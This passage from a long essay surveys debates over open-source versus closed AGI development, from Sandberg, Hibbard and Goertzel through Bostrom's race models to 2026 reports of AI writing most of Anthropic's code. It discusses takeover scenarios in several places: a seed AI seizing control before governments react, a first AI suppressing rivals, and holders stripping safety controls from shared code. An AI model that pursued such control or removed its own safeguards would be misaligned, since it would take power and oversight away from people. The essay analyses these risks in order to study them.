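The top right-hand case resembled a proposal from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The centre wanted a single international project to develop nanotechnology first and then give everyone a restricted version, so that nobody would need to start a rival project. Sandberg disagreed with much of this, but he thought people who expected a seed to be powerful and difficult would reason the same way.

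His advice about sharing code depended on the answers to the same questions. If AI is almost certain to be safe, or will only shake up the world a little, publishing code makes sense because it speeds the work. If a seed is hard to build, publishing makes little difference, except that knowledgeable outsiders can criticise the design. If a seed is easy and dangerous, people who know this will either keep quiet or ask for the raids. Sandberg understood Yudkowsky to believe that a seed was possible, powerful and not too hard. He thought some people were probably already working on seeds in secret, and wrote that if he believed in easy seeds himself, he "would be seriously worried".

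Sandberg usefully showed that whether openness is good or bad depends on the kind of AI. But he overlooked the difference between building a seed and running one. Suppose a project spends ten years and a billion dollars on a seed that runs on a few thousand dollars' worth of computers. The threshold is very high for anyone starting from nothing, but it disappears for everybody else if the project publishes the finished program. His claim that publishing hardly matters when seeds are hard to build is therefore reasonable for early plans and fragments of code, but wrong for a working seed that is cheap to run.

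### Hibbard's case for public scrutiny

Bill Hibbard had argued with the Singularity Institute on the SL4 list about what values an AI should have and who should decide. His page *SIAI critique* accuses the institute of contempt for democracy and for the general public. In 2008 Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, made the political argument for openness that the plan of 2000 had lacked. It goes roughly like this:

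1. Modern societies rely on experts who act for other people, as politicians do for voters and managers do for shareholders.
2. An agent of this kind may serve its own interests instead. People guard against such corruption mainly by making sure they can see what their agents are doing.
3. A superhuman AI would affect everyone, so its designers and the people who fund them act for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not".
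4. The stakes are so high that the temptation to abuse this position would be intense.
5. The public therefore needs to see their work, including the AI's source code.

He worried as much about a small group using AI to rule everyone else as about an AI turning on people. He also thought nuclear weapons were a poor precedent for secrecy. Their owners have reasons not to use them, because a nuclear war would destroy factories and discredit whoever started it. An elite could use a powerful AI selfishly without destroying anything, and could also use it to stop others from building one.

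Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly as it changed. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would not change. Hibbard thought this distinction failed because intentions also have to exist in a physical machine. Even if a proof were possible, he argued, it might contain errors, as published proofs often do, and outsiders would need the source code to check that the AI matched it.

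His own experience was encouraging. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, which he describes as the first open-source system for displaying data in three dimensions. None of the problems he had feared occurred, and its users' generosity often surprised him. He admitted that this was only an anecdote, and a malicious user of Vis5D could not have done much harm.

Hibbard's first three steps are persuasive, and they expose a weakness in the institute's position. He asked how the institute intended to enforce strict rules on AI design if it despised politics, and wondered whether it planned to build an AI that took control before governments could react. The plan of 2000 had described almost exactly that. The other steps do not fully support the fifth, however. Auditors check a company's accounts for its shareholders without publishing its bank passwords. Similarly, a government could let independent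 experts read the code in a secure building without letting them take a copy. This would provide much of the scrutiny Hibbard wanted, but people would have to trust whoever chose the experts, and he was trying to avoid that kind of trust.

Hibbard recognised that malicious or incompetent people might use open code to build harmful AIs. He argued that good people should build theirs first and use them to stop the bad ones. He expected democratic governments to win a race based on an open design because they had more resources than anyone else. He thought they would have time, because AI would improve gradually up to human level and might then need years or decades to learn before it improved explosively. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could count on having time to react. He drew a comparison with a mass of plutonium, where the number of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second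 even if each generation is only 0.06% larger than the last. The comparison shows that a runaway process can be too fast for people to react to, but it doesn't show that AI will be such a process.

### Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) were more cautious than Hibbard. They thought it impossible to guarantee that an AI would be Friendly, and looked for ways to improve the odds. They preferred open development but called their reasons "qualitative" and acknowledged arguments on the other side.

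They distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, even if its members were saints. A closed group could also fail to keep its AI safe from bad people, because its leaders might become corrupt, an outside power might seize the project, or a member might defect for money or after a quarrel. Open code would get more criticism, from programmers looking for bugs and theorists looking for design flaws. They cited "Linus's law", Raymond's saying that with enough eyes on the code, every bug is easy for somebody. But people have to look in the right place, and Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source software that protected a large share of the world's websites, went unnoticed for two years until 2014.

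They responded to the risk that terrorists would fork an open AI by pointing out that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it. People who can turn advanced research into a working machine rarely join such groups. They did not know how strong this protection was. It depends on the work remaining difficult, and a finished AI that could explain its own code would make the work somewhat easier.

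They also doubted that governments could keep control. If a breakthrough convinced everyone that human-level AI was near, some countries would continue whatever others decided, and hidden AI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban before then would have to distinguish AI that could lead to general intelligence from useful products, and a recent workshop of a dozen specialists had failed to agree on a test for that.

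Their nine suggestions were:

1. Give the AI the ability to learn about ethics in all its forms.
2. Teach it through plenty of ethical interaction, suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it closely to the "Global Brain", meaning humanity and its computers as one network.
6. Help people with very different views to reach agreement.
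7. Create a community of AIs that support one another.
8. Develop the software and the ethical theory together.
9. Build advanced AI sooner rather than later, before people who care little about ethics can do it by brute force.

Some of these suggestions fit open development well, particularly the fifth and sixth. The first four are instructions to the builders, and an open project cannot make anyone follow them. Even if OpenCog's developers had kept self-improvement slow, somebody with a copy of the code could have quickly removed the delay. The last suggestion makes this more likely, since anyone who thinks that being early is safer has a reason to remove it.

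### Many holders, each able to launch

A group that shares an unfinished AI for inspection also gives every recipient the means to finish it, change its goals and start it. If the AI can rapidly improve itself, everyone's safety then depends on the hastiest recipient. Robert Bradbury noticed this problem in August 1999 while arguing for openness. He hoped that millions of private computers running an open-source AI could outdo any machine the military built. But he saw "a thread of darkness" in the idea, because one person could switch off the safety controls and let the AI modify itself.

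If *n* organisations hold the code and each independently has a 5% chance of launching an unsafe AI, the chance that none does is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one organisation, about 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty.

Hibbard's public scrutiny might reduce each holder's risk, but if it halved the risk to 2.5%, ten holders would still have a 22% chance of at least one disaster among them. For the ten together to be as safe as a single holder at 5%, each would need a risk of about 0.5%.

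Secrecy doesn't guarantee a single holder either. Three competing closed projects, each with a 10% risk because few outsiders check its work, would together have a 27% chance of disaster, which is worse than the ten open holders at 2.5% each. These figures are invented, but they show that the formula does not automatically favour closed development. Anyone who uses it against openness also has to say how many secret projects there would be and how careful they would be.

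The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, and in several ways they would not be:

- **They share the code.** If the danger comes from one mistake in the original design, either every copy is unsafe or none is. Ten launches are then hardly riskier than one.
- **They watch one another.** A near-disaster at one organisation may make the others more careful, but news that a rival has almost finished may make them hurry.
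- **The first launch may be the last.** If the first AI can stop all the others, only its safety matters. But the organisation that launches first has probably spent less time on checks than the average holder, so 5% is too low for it.

The right to fork, meaning to copy a program's code and develop it separately, protects users of ordinary software but doesn't solve this problem. In 2010 developers of the free office suite OpenOffice feared what its new owner, Oracle, would do with it, so they copied the code and continued it as LibreOffice. Users could switch and ignore Oracle. Nobody can ignore a dangerous AI by running a different one, although a good AI might help people foresee the dangerous one's attacks and defend themselves. For that defence to work, good AIs would have to stay about as capable as bad ones. This requires that no AI can suddenly become far more capable than the others,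 that nobody adds secret improvements to the public code and keeps the advantage, and that careless developers don't progress faster than careful ones.

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) replied to people who feared that open development would give AI to "bad guys". He and Hibbard had just published an article and a petition for transparent AI. He granted that a particular finished AI might be safer with a small, well-meaning group, and that there was a reasonable case for secrecy if AI depended on one simple trick. But he thought an AI was more likely to combine many complicated parts, which would take years to develop and would leak as employees changed jobs. He added that a large community could improve parts that no company cared about.

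He compared three dangers: that malicious people get the AI, that well-meaning people make a mistake with it, and that a company or an army builds it for narrow purposes. Openness makes the first more likely, but he thought it made the other two less likely because an open AI would be better designed. Comparing all three is sensible, and much better than considering only the first. But his conclusion depends on the open AI being better designed, and his evidence for that was little more than the general quality of large open-source projects. He gave OpenAI as one example of an open project too rich for a big company to buy, but it later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped publishing its strongest models.

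### Whether the gains would stay with one project

The many-launchers argument is most alarming if one AI can go from obscurity to dominance by itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. In Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. AIs with different designs store what they learn in different forms. Two of them may see the same apple and form concepts of it that neither can read in the other.
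2. Programmers can therefore share raw data between AIs, but not what an AI has learned from the data. As computing gets cheaper, it becomes easier for each AI to do its own learning.
3. Improvements to an AI's source code are even harder to pass on, because they fit only the design they were made for.
4. An AI that could understand another's improvement and adapt it would be able to do AI research itself, so a takeoff could already have begun.
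5. Each AI's gains therefore mostly stay with that AI and build on one another there.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of many specialised AIs that could match a person only by working together. He compared it to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. He thought an AI would need a whole mind to do biological research as well as a person, and that such a mind could then learn other jobs.

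In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, as with steam-powered cars and networks of tubes that carried letters by air pressure. Then people learn what works and settle on standards, and inventors who insist on their own standards fall behind. He thought AI researchers had shared little because they wanted to write papers, whereas companies that sell software try hard to make their products compatible. He also thought an AI would need more knowledge than a loner starting from scratch could supply. On this view, an AI that improved itself in isolation would lose to a community that exchanged improvements, so no single launch would decide everything.

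Yudkowsky allowed one exception to his argument for local gains. AIs built by the same programmers on the same design might be able to trade what they had learned. An open-source project that everyone copied would create a large population of such AIs. His argument therefore applies best to incompatible projects, and widespread use of one open design would weaken it. Even if AIs traded freely, however, he expected that humans, like a country unable to adopt any of the new technology, would be left behind unless the AIs cared about them.

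A 2023 LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, checked Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions and judged Hanson slightly more accurate overall. On sharing, it points out that programmers routinely reuse part of a network trained for one task in another, and can even merge some networks by averaging their weights. Readers disagreed about who had been right about this. Averaging usually works only when the networks started from the same trained model, and developers of large models mostly train each new one from scratch. But hobbyists had transferred ability another way, by training small open models on text generated by GPT-4.

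Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about what has happened since. AIs do not usually read one another's weights, as Yudkowsky said, but he had not considered that they can learn from one another's output, which spreads abilities even between different designs. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have come much closer to that than he expected. But they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and he had also said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

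Yudkowsky himself treated it as unsettled whether a takeoff would happen in one project or across the whole economy. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published in 2013, lists this among the questions that need research. Even if the gains stay with one project, that project need not be small. The LessWrong post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* questions why Yudkowsky thought an organisation like MIRI could beat Google or the American military to human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that "nothing" happens when the government tries to develop AI, though he added that this might change. So far the post has been right about size, since the leading models come from companies with thousands of employees and vast amounts of computing power.

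### Where the two sides stood by 2026

Yudkowsky no longer defends either the open industry or the private team. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects both, since the "anyone" in its title includes a careful private team. On this view, openness is dangerous mainly because it makes a ban harder to enforce. Governments can inspect a few large companies but cannot recall a program that thousands of people have copied. A worldwide ban would need a powerful authority to enforce it, so Hibbard's question about who watches the people in charge still needs an answer.

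Hanson's view of the danger is less clear, and readers of the 2023 post disagreed about it. One put his estimate of the chance of disaster below 1%, while another remembered him giving about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The second reader suggested that people had misunderstood what Hanson meant by "doom".

Hibbard continued to argue for public scrutiny. His website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists an article called "We Need AI Transparency" that he sent to the *New York Times* in August 2019, but the newspaper did not print it.

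Goertzel still wants open, decentralised AI, and wants it soon. In 2026, Liron Shapira asked him in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* whether he would speed up or slow down all AI research if he could. He said he would speed it up, because he thought he would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. He was most worried about the period between the first human-level AI and superintelligence. He thought the two realistic options for that period were for many groups in every country to have their own AIs, or for a few leaders such as Trump, Xi and Putin to have one each. He preferred the first, and did not think a wise and democratic world government was a realistic alternative.

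The old disagreement about how fast AI would improve no longer explains why Goertzel and Yudkowsky differ over openness. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI to grow slowly within a human economy, and hoped to persuade Goertzel to prepare for something much faster. Goertzel had also suggested that speed was a key point in Hibbard's dispute with the institute. In 2026 Goertzel expected a human-level AI to become superintelligent within months, but still favoured openness.

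His optimism now depends on the first AI's character. He told Shapira that he had a fairly rigorous mathematical argument that an AI which starts out compassionate, with the right design, will probably remain so as it rewrites itself. He had also tried to show that an AI which starts out nasty would become kind, but had not convinced himself. If he is right about the first claim and right to doubt the second, the outcome depends heavily on an AI's starting goals, which anyone with a copy of an open-source AI can change.

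## What models of openness and competition predict

A few months after OpenAI's founders announced that openness would be part of its identity, Bostrom examined whether more openness would be good for the world in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He treated openness as several separate choices, because a developer can publish its goals without its code, or its safety methods without its data.

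In the short term, he thought sharing code, scientific findings or data would spread useful techniques at almost no cost, and he saw little harm in sharing safety methods, capabilities or goals. He made narrow exceptions, such as code for autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the medium term. A law forcing every company to share might reduce research, because companies invest partly to profit from ideas their rivals lack, but a single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed research up.

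His long-term verdicts differ more:

| What a developer shares | Long-term verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific findings | Probably harmful late in a race, less so early on | Rivals draw level with the leader |
| Data | Much the same as code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety methods | Good | Outsiders can use and improve them, if they don't reveal too much else |
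| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Mostly good | Projects with widely shared aims gain support, and rivals trust each other more |

The conclusion about code assumes that future generations matter as much as people alive today, which makes avoiding extinction more important than getting superintelligence early. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cared mainly about people alive today might accept more risk to get it sooner.

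### How openness shrinks a lead

Bostrom worried that sharing code and science would leave the leading developer no time to be careful. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Developers with the same algorithms and code differ mainly in computing power and data. They are therefore closer together, and more of them are near the front.
2. Some safety work may be impossible until the rest of the AI is finished. In Bostrom's example, a control method takes six more months to design, build and test.
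3. A leader with a year's advantage can do this work and still finish first. A leader with two months' advantage cannot.
4. If the leader stops anyway, a less careful developer may take the lead. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the work.

A small lead also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can use it without losing the lead. In the many-launchers argument, each extra holder of the code adds a chance of disaster even if nobody hurries. Bostrom's mechanism increases that risk because the extra holders also make careful developers less careful.

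If developers can do most of the safety work before the AI is finished, a small lead matters less. Bostrom also thought that sharing code long before the end of the race would do little harm, because the code would have spread by the end anyway. A project might therefore start open and close later. This approach is riskier for a seed AI, because its developers might publish the decisive program while it still looked like early work.

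### Oversight and dispersed power

Bostrom weighed this against the help that outsiders could give, making Hibbard's case for public scrutiny more specific. Developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety than on performance, since everyone benefits from safety, while better performance mostly benefits the owner. Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety and supervise a project's plans without necessarily getting all its code.

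Openness could also keep one group from monopolising AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that closer competition makes a monopoly less likely, but who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. Shared code helps small groups if ideas are scarce, but if computing power is scarce, it gives more influence to the governments and companies that already own the most computers.

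A simple model in Bostrom's notes illustrates the second case. Suppose an AI needs three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in time, and so a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, which makes it about 276 times as likely to succeed. If everybody publishes and only one idea is still missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely as a lone researcher to find it. Openness therefore helps the lone programmers of the early mailing lists, but if the last idea sets off a rapid takeoff, openness also makes it more likely that a small group will end up with everything.

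Dispersing power is also dangerous, because if some future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, one of many independent groups will probably use it eventually. Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, raise the risk of extinction.

### A race for the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the connection between a lead and safety into a small mathematical model. It uses these symbols:

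- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters. If it is large, a team gains little by comparison when it cuts corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the hostility between teams. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.
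- *Δ* is the lead, the best team's capability minus the next team's.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety.

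The result depends on what the teams know. In each case *s* stops at 1:

- **No team knows any capability, even its own.** Every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** It chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The most capable team wins, with *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and hostility is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team has no reason to compete, because it would have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

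If the developers share their code and the lead falls to 0.1, safety drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, which is a numerical example of Bostrom's mechanism. But sharing may also reduce hostility, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to hurry. If hostility also fell to 0.2, safety would be 0.5 and the risk 50%, lower than before anyone shared. The rivals would have to believe the promise to share, though, and a project that plans to start open and close later cannot make that promise convincingly.

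The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. With hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception in the table is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

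Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but their conclusion that information increases the danger does not always hold. With *µ* = 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no need to cut corners on safety.

### Testing the assumptions

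In this model only one team wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has three laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early makes a laboratory more likely to win but does not guarantee it. A laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes winning a matter of chance. A country that loses a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small enough, two countries can both pause and neither has a reason to break the pause. *W* plays the same role as *e* in the older model, so both models support making defeat less harmful to the loser.

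The race model also assumes that a team can become safer only by slowing down. It leaves out published safety methods, which might make every team safer without slowing any of them down. It also leaves out what people learn about safety over time, which is the main benefit of delay in Gan's model. Companies do face a trade-off between safety and speed, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

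Each team chooses its level of safety only once, which affects the result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. A safety threshold rises steadily, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back even without a regulator, because a disaster would end their own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist.

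In this setting, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and that poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous in a single short race but useful in a long one, where a firm can respond if the other breaks a tacit agreement to hold back.

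*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race. Players' unsafe choices depended on whether they were behind and on what their opponent did, which fits the formula in which weaker teams take more risks. But this is weak evidence about AI companies, because the patterns came from exploratory analyses of a short game in which the risk fell on individual players rather than on everyone.

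In the race model, a regulator that required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9 would keep the risk at or below 10%, however many teams there were. But such a rule would be hard to enforce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states can sometimes restrain a race among their own companies but will find it much harder to restrain one another, and that racing encourages secrecy.

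In Gan's model, a safety agreement reduces risk far more if it also limits the speed of development. He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of each laboratory's computing power cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If they also accept a common speed limit, the risk falls to 4%.

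### When nobody can get ahead

Gan's model also leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about openness from Bostrom's. A laboratory in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay sufficiently lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. For *N* identical racing laboratories, the required reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain in total. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the required reduction is about 0.083. For comparison, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

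The prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083, and another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the risk it adds. If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier, so none can win by hurrying, and each one's research raises the whole shared risk. Only the discount rate remains, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.0025, as it would be for a single body acting for all three. In Gan's main case, the takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%. He took the 75% assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he assumes 25% instead, the risk still falls, to about 4%.

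In Bostrom's model, rivals can win by adding private work to what is public, whereas rivals in Gan's model have nothing private to add. Gan acknowledges that in practice releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. This suggests that partial openness about code may be worse than either extreme, since it narrows the gap between rivals but preserves the prize for winning. Gan also assumes that the laboratories are equally worried about catastrophe. If one of them thought the danger was imaginary, its published research would advance everyone's AI, and the others could not slow it down.

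### One merged project

Merging the competitors into one project would remove the race between them without requiring them to publish their work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses an international "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Members would pay the large fixed costs of safety and security once, not once per company, and could halt the work if a member raised serious concerns. A project with democratic governments from every region might also have more legitimacy than a company.

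Most later proposals have been less global. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers merging only the Western developers. A single project would end the race among them and might be harder to steal from. But China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the results. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and may try to look more responsible than their rivals.

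In the race model, China's response could cancel the safety benefit of a merger. With *µ* = 1 and everyone's capability known, a merger that reduces the number of teams from five to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42% if hostility stays at 0.5. If the merger raises hostility to 1, the risk stays at 67%. The calculation leaves out any lead the merged team might gain by pooling its computers, which is one of the main arguments for merging.

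Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No Western competitor would be left to expose abuses by the merged project, which would work closely with a single government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but the project might ignore them once it had enough power. Forethought was very uncertain about this and thought nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

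Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026, makes a tentative case for a project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that ran communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block them but would need other members' votes to pass them.

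This partly addresses the worry about power, because the allies would have a formal means of resisting Washington. The vote would not help much if Washington ignored it, so the plan also gives every founder access to switches that can shut down the data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such a project would still need coordination that may be unprecedented and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any one of its members.

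A merged project could also lose the ability to slow down, which is a large part of the reason to merge. If a government sets up the project to beat China, the project's leaders will find it politically hard to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore urges the leaders of any American project to be ready to abandon rapid AGI development if they find they cannot do it safely.

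Bostrom (2025) developed an alternative closer to present arrangements in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Companies would build AGI under government rules, and people around the world could buy shares in them. This opens ownership rather than code. In the race model, a rival that owned part of the winner would have a lower *e*, and the leader would not have to give up any of its lead. People with no money to invest would gain little unless governments shared the proceeds, and shareholders might push the companies to move faster.

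### Slow and fast takeoffs

The race model best fits a takeoff of days or weeks. Whoever starts first may gain a permanent advantage, because the others have no time to respond. A team with a two-month lead could win but could not complete six months of safety work without losing that lead, so Bostrom's worry about narrow leads applies most strongly here. Musk's hope of giving everyone AI is weakest in this case, because people who start with equal access to the code would not stay equal for long.

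If takeoff lasts years, a developer that pauses for six months may lose customers but can still catch up. Bostrom's mechanism still operates, but a developer gains less by ignoring safety. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on a contest long enough for firms to see and respond to each other's moves. Outside experts have time to find faults too, so oversight is more useful.

Gan's main results point in the same direction when he doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36. When the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, he can no longer reproduce his starting race, in which laboratories put half their computing power into research. If he leaves the strength of the contest unchanged, the laboratories race even faster. His model therefore covers a fairly slow takeoff and offers little evidence about the hard takeoff Yudkowsky expected.

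A fast takeoff strengthens the arguments both for and against merging. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough. That makes a pause by a single project more valuable and a badly run project more dangerous. With a slower takeoff, competitors soon catch up and a monopoly is less necessary. The January 2026 proposal's author had become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thought a muted intelligence explosion more likely.

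Sharing safety methods and reducing hostility help at either speed. A rule that binds every developer should also reduce risk more than one developer's restraint. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the common pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%; if all three do, it falls to 6%. But governments need time to agree on such a rule and check that developers obey it, so in a takeoff lasting days it would help only if it were already in force.

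## What has been observed since AI began to help build AI

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software. The share had been a few percent until February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports these figures and says that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable. But AI now does enough of the work that it is possible to test what the early authors expected about how self-improvement would arrive, who would control it and how fast rivals would catch up.

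### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic measured Claude's contribution in several ways:

| Measure | Result | How Anthropic got it |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counting lines |
| Researchers' output with AI, compared with no AI | 4 times as much (median) | Asking 130 staff in March 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model judged each session |
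| Speeding up a program that trains a small AI | 52 times as fast in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | Timing the program |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time | A Claude model compared the two |

Favaro and Clark concede that the count of code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. They also suspect that the staff guessed somewhat too high. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff use now, but the experiment is a reason to distrust the factor of four.

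The timed program is better evidence, because the goal is fixed and every version has to pass the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. This is close to the job Yudkowsky gave his self-optimizing compiler, and the AI has clearly surpassed people at it, although somebody had already decided what counts as an improvement.

The last row of the table is about judgment, which is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only what had happened up to then. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 scored 51%, and the rise to 64% since then is more informative than the 64% itself. Since the researcher had gone wrong every time,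 that score does not mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents researched whether a weak AI can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, in 800 hours of combined running time and for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

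OpenAI gives a similar account. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

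An agent that "can" do a job, as that definition of an intern requires, may not do it reliably. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November, when its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a model after training. So an agent may sometimes finish a job that takes days and still fail at more than half of the jobs that take an afternoon.

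Favaro and Clark also report large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. People are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and noticing when an approach is a dead end. An AI that cannot tell which results to trust cannot tell whether a change was an improvement, which is the problem Zitong Yang described.

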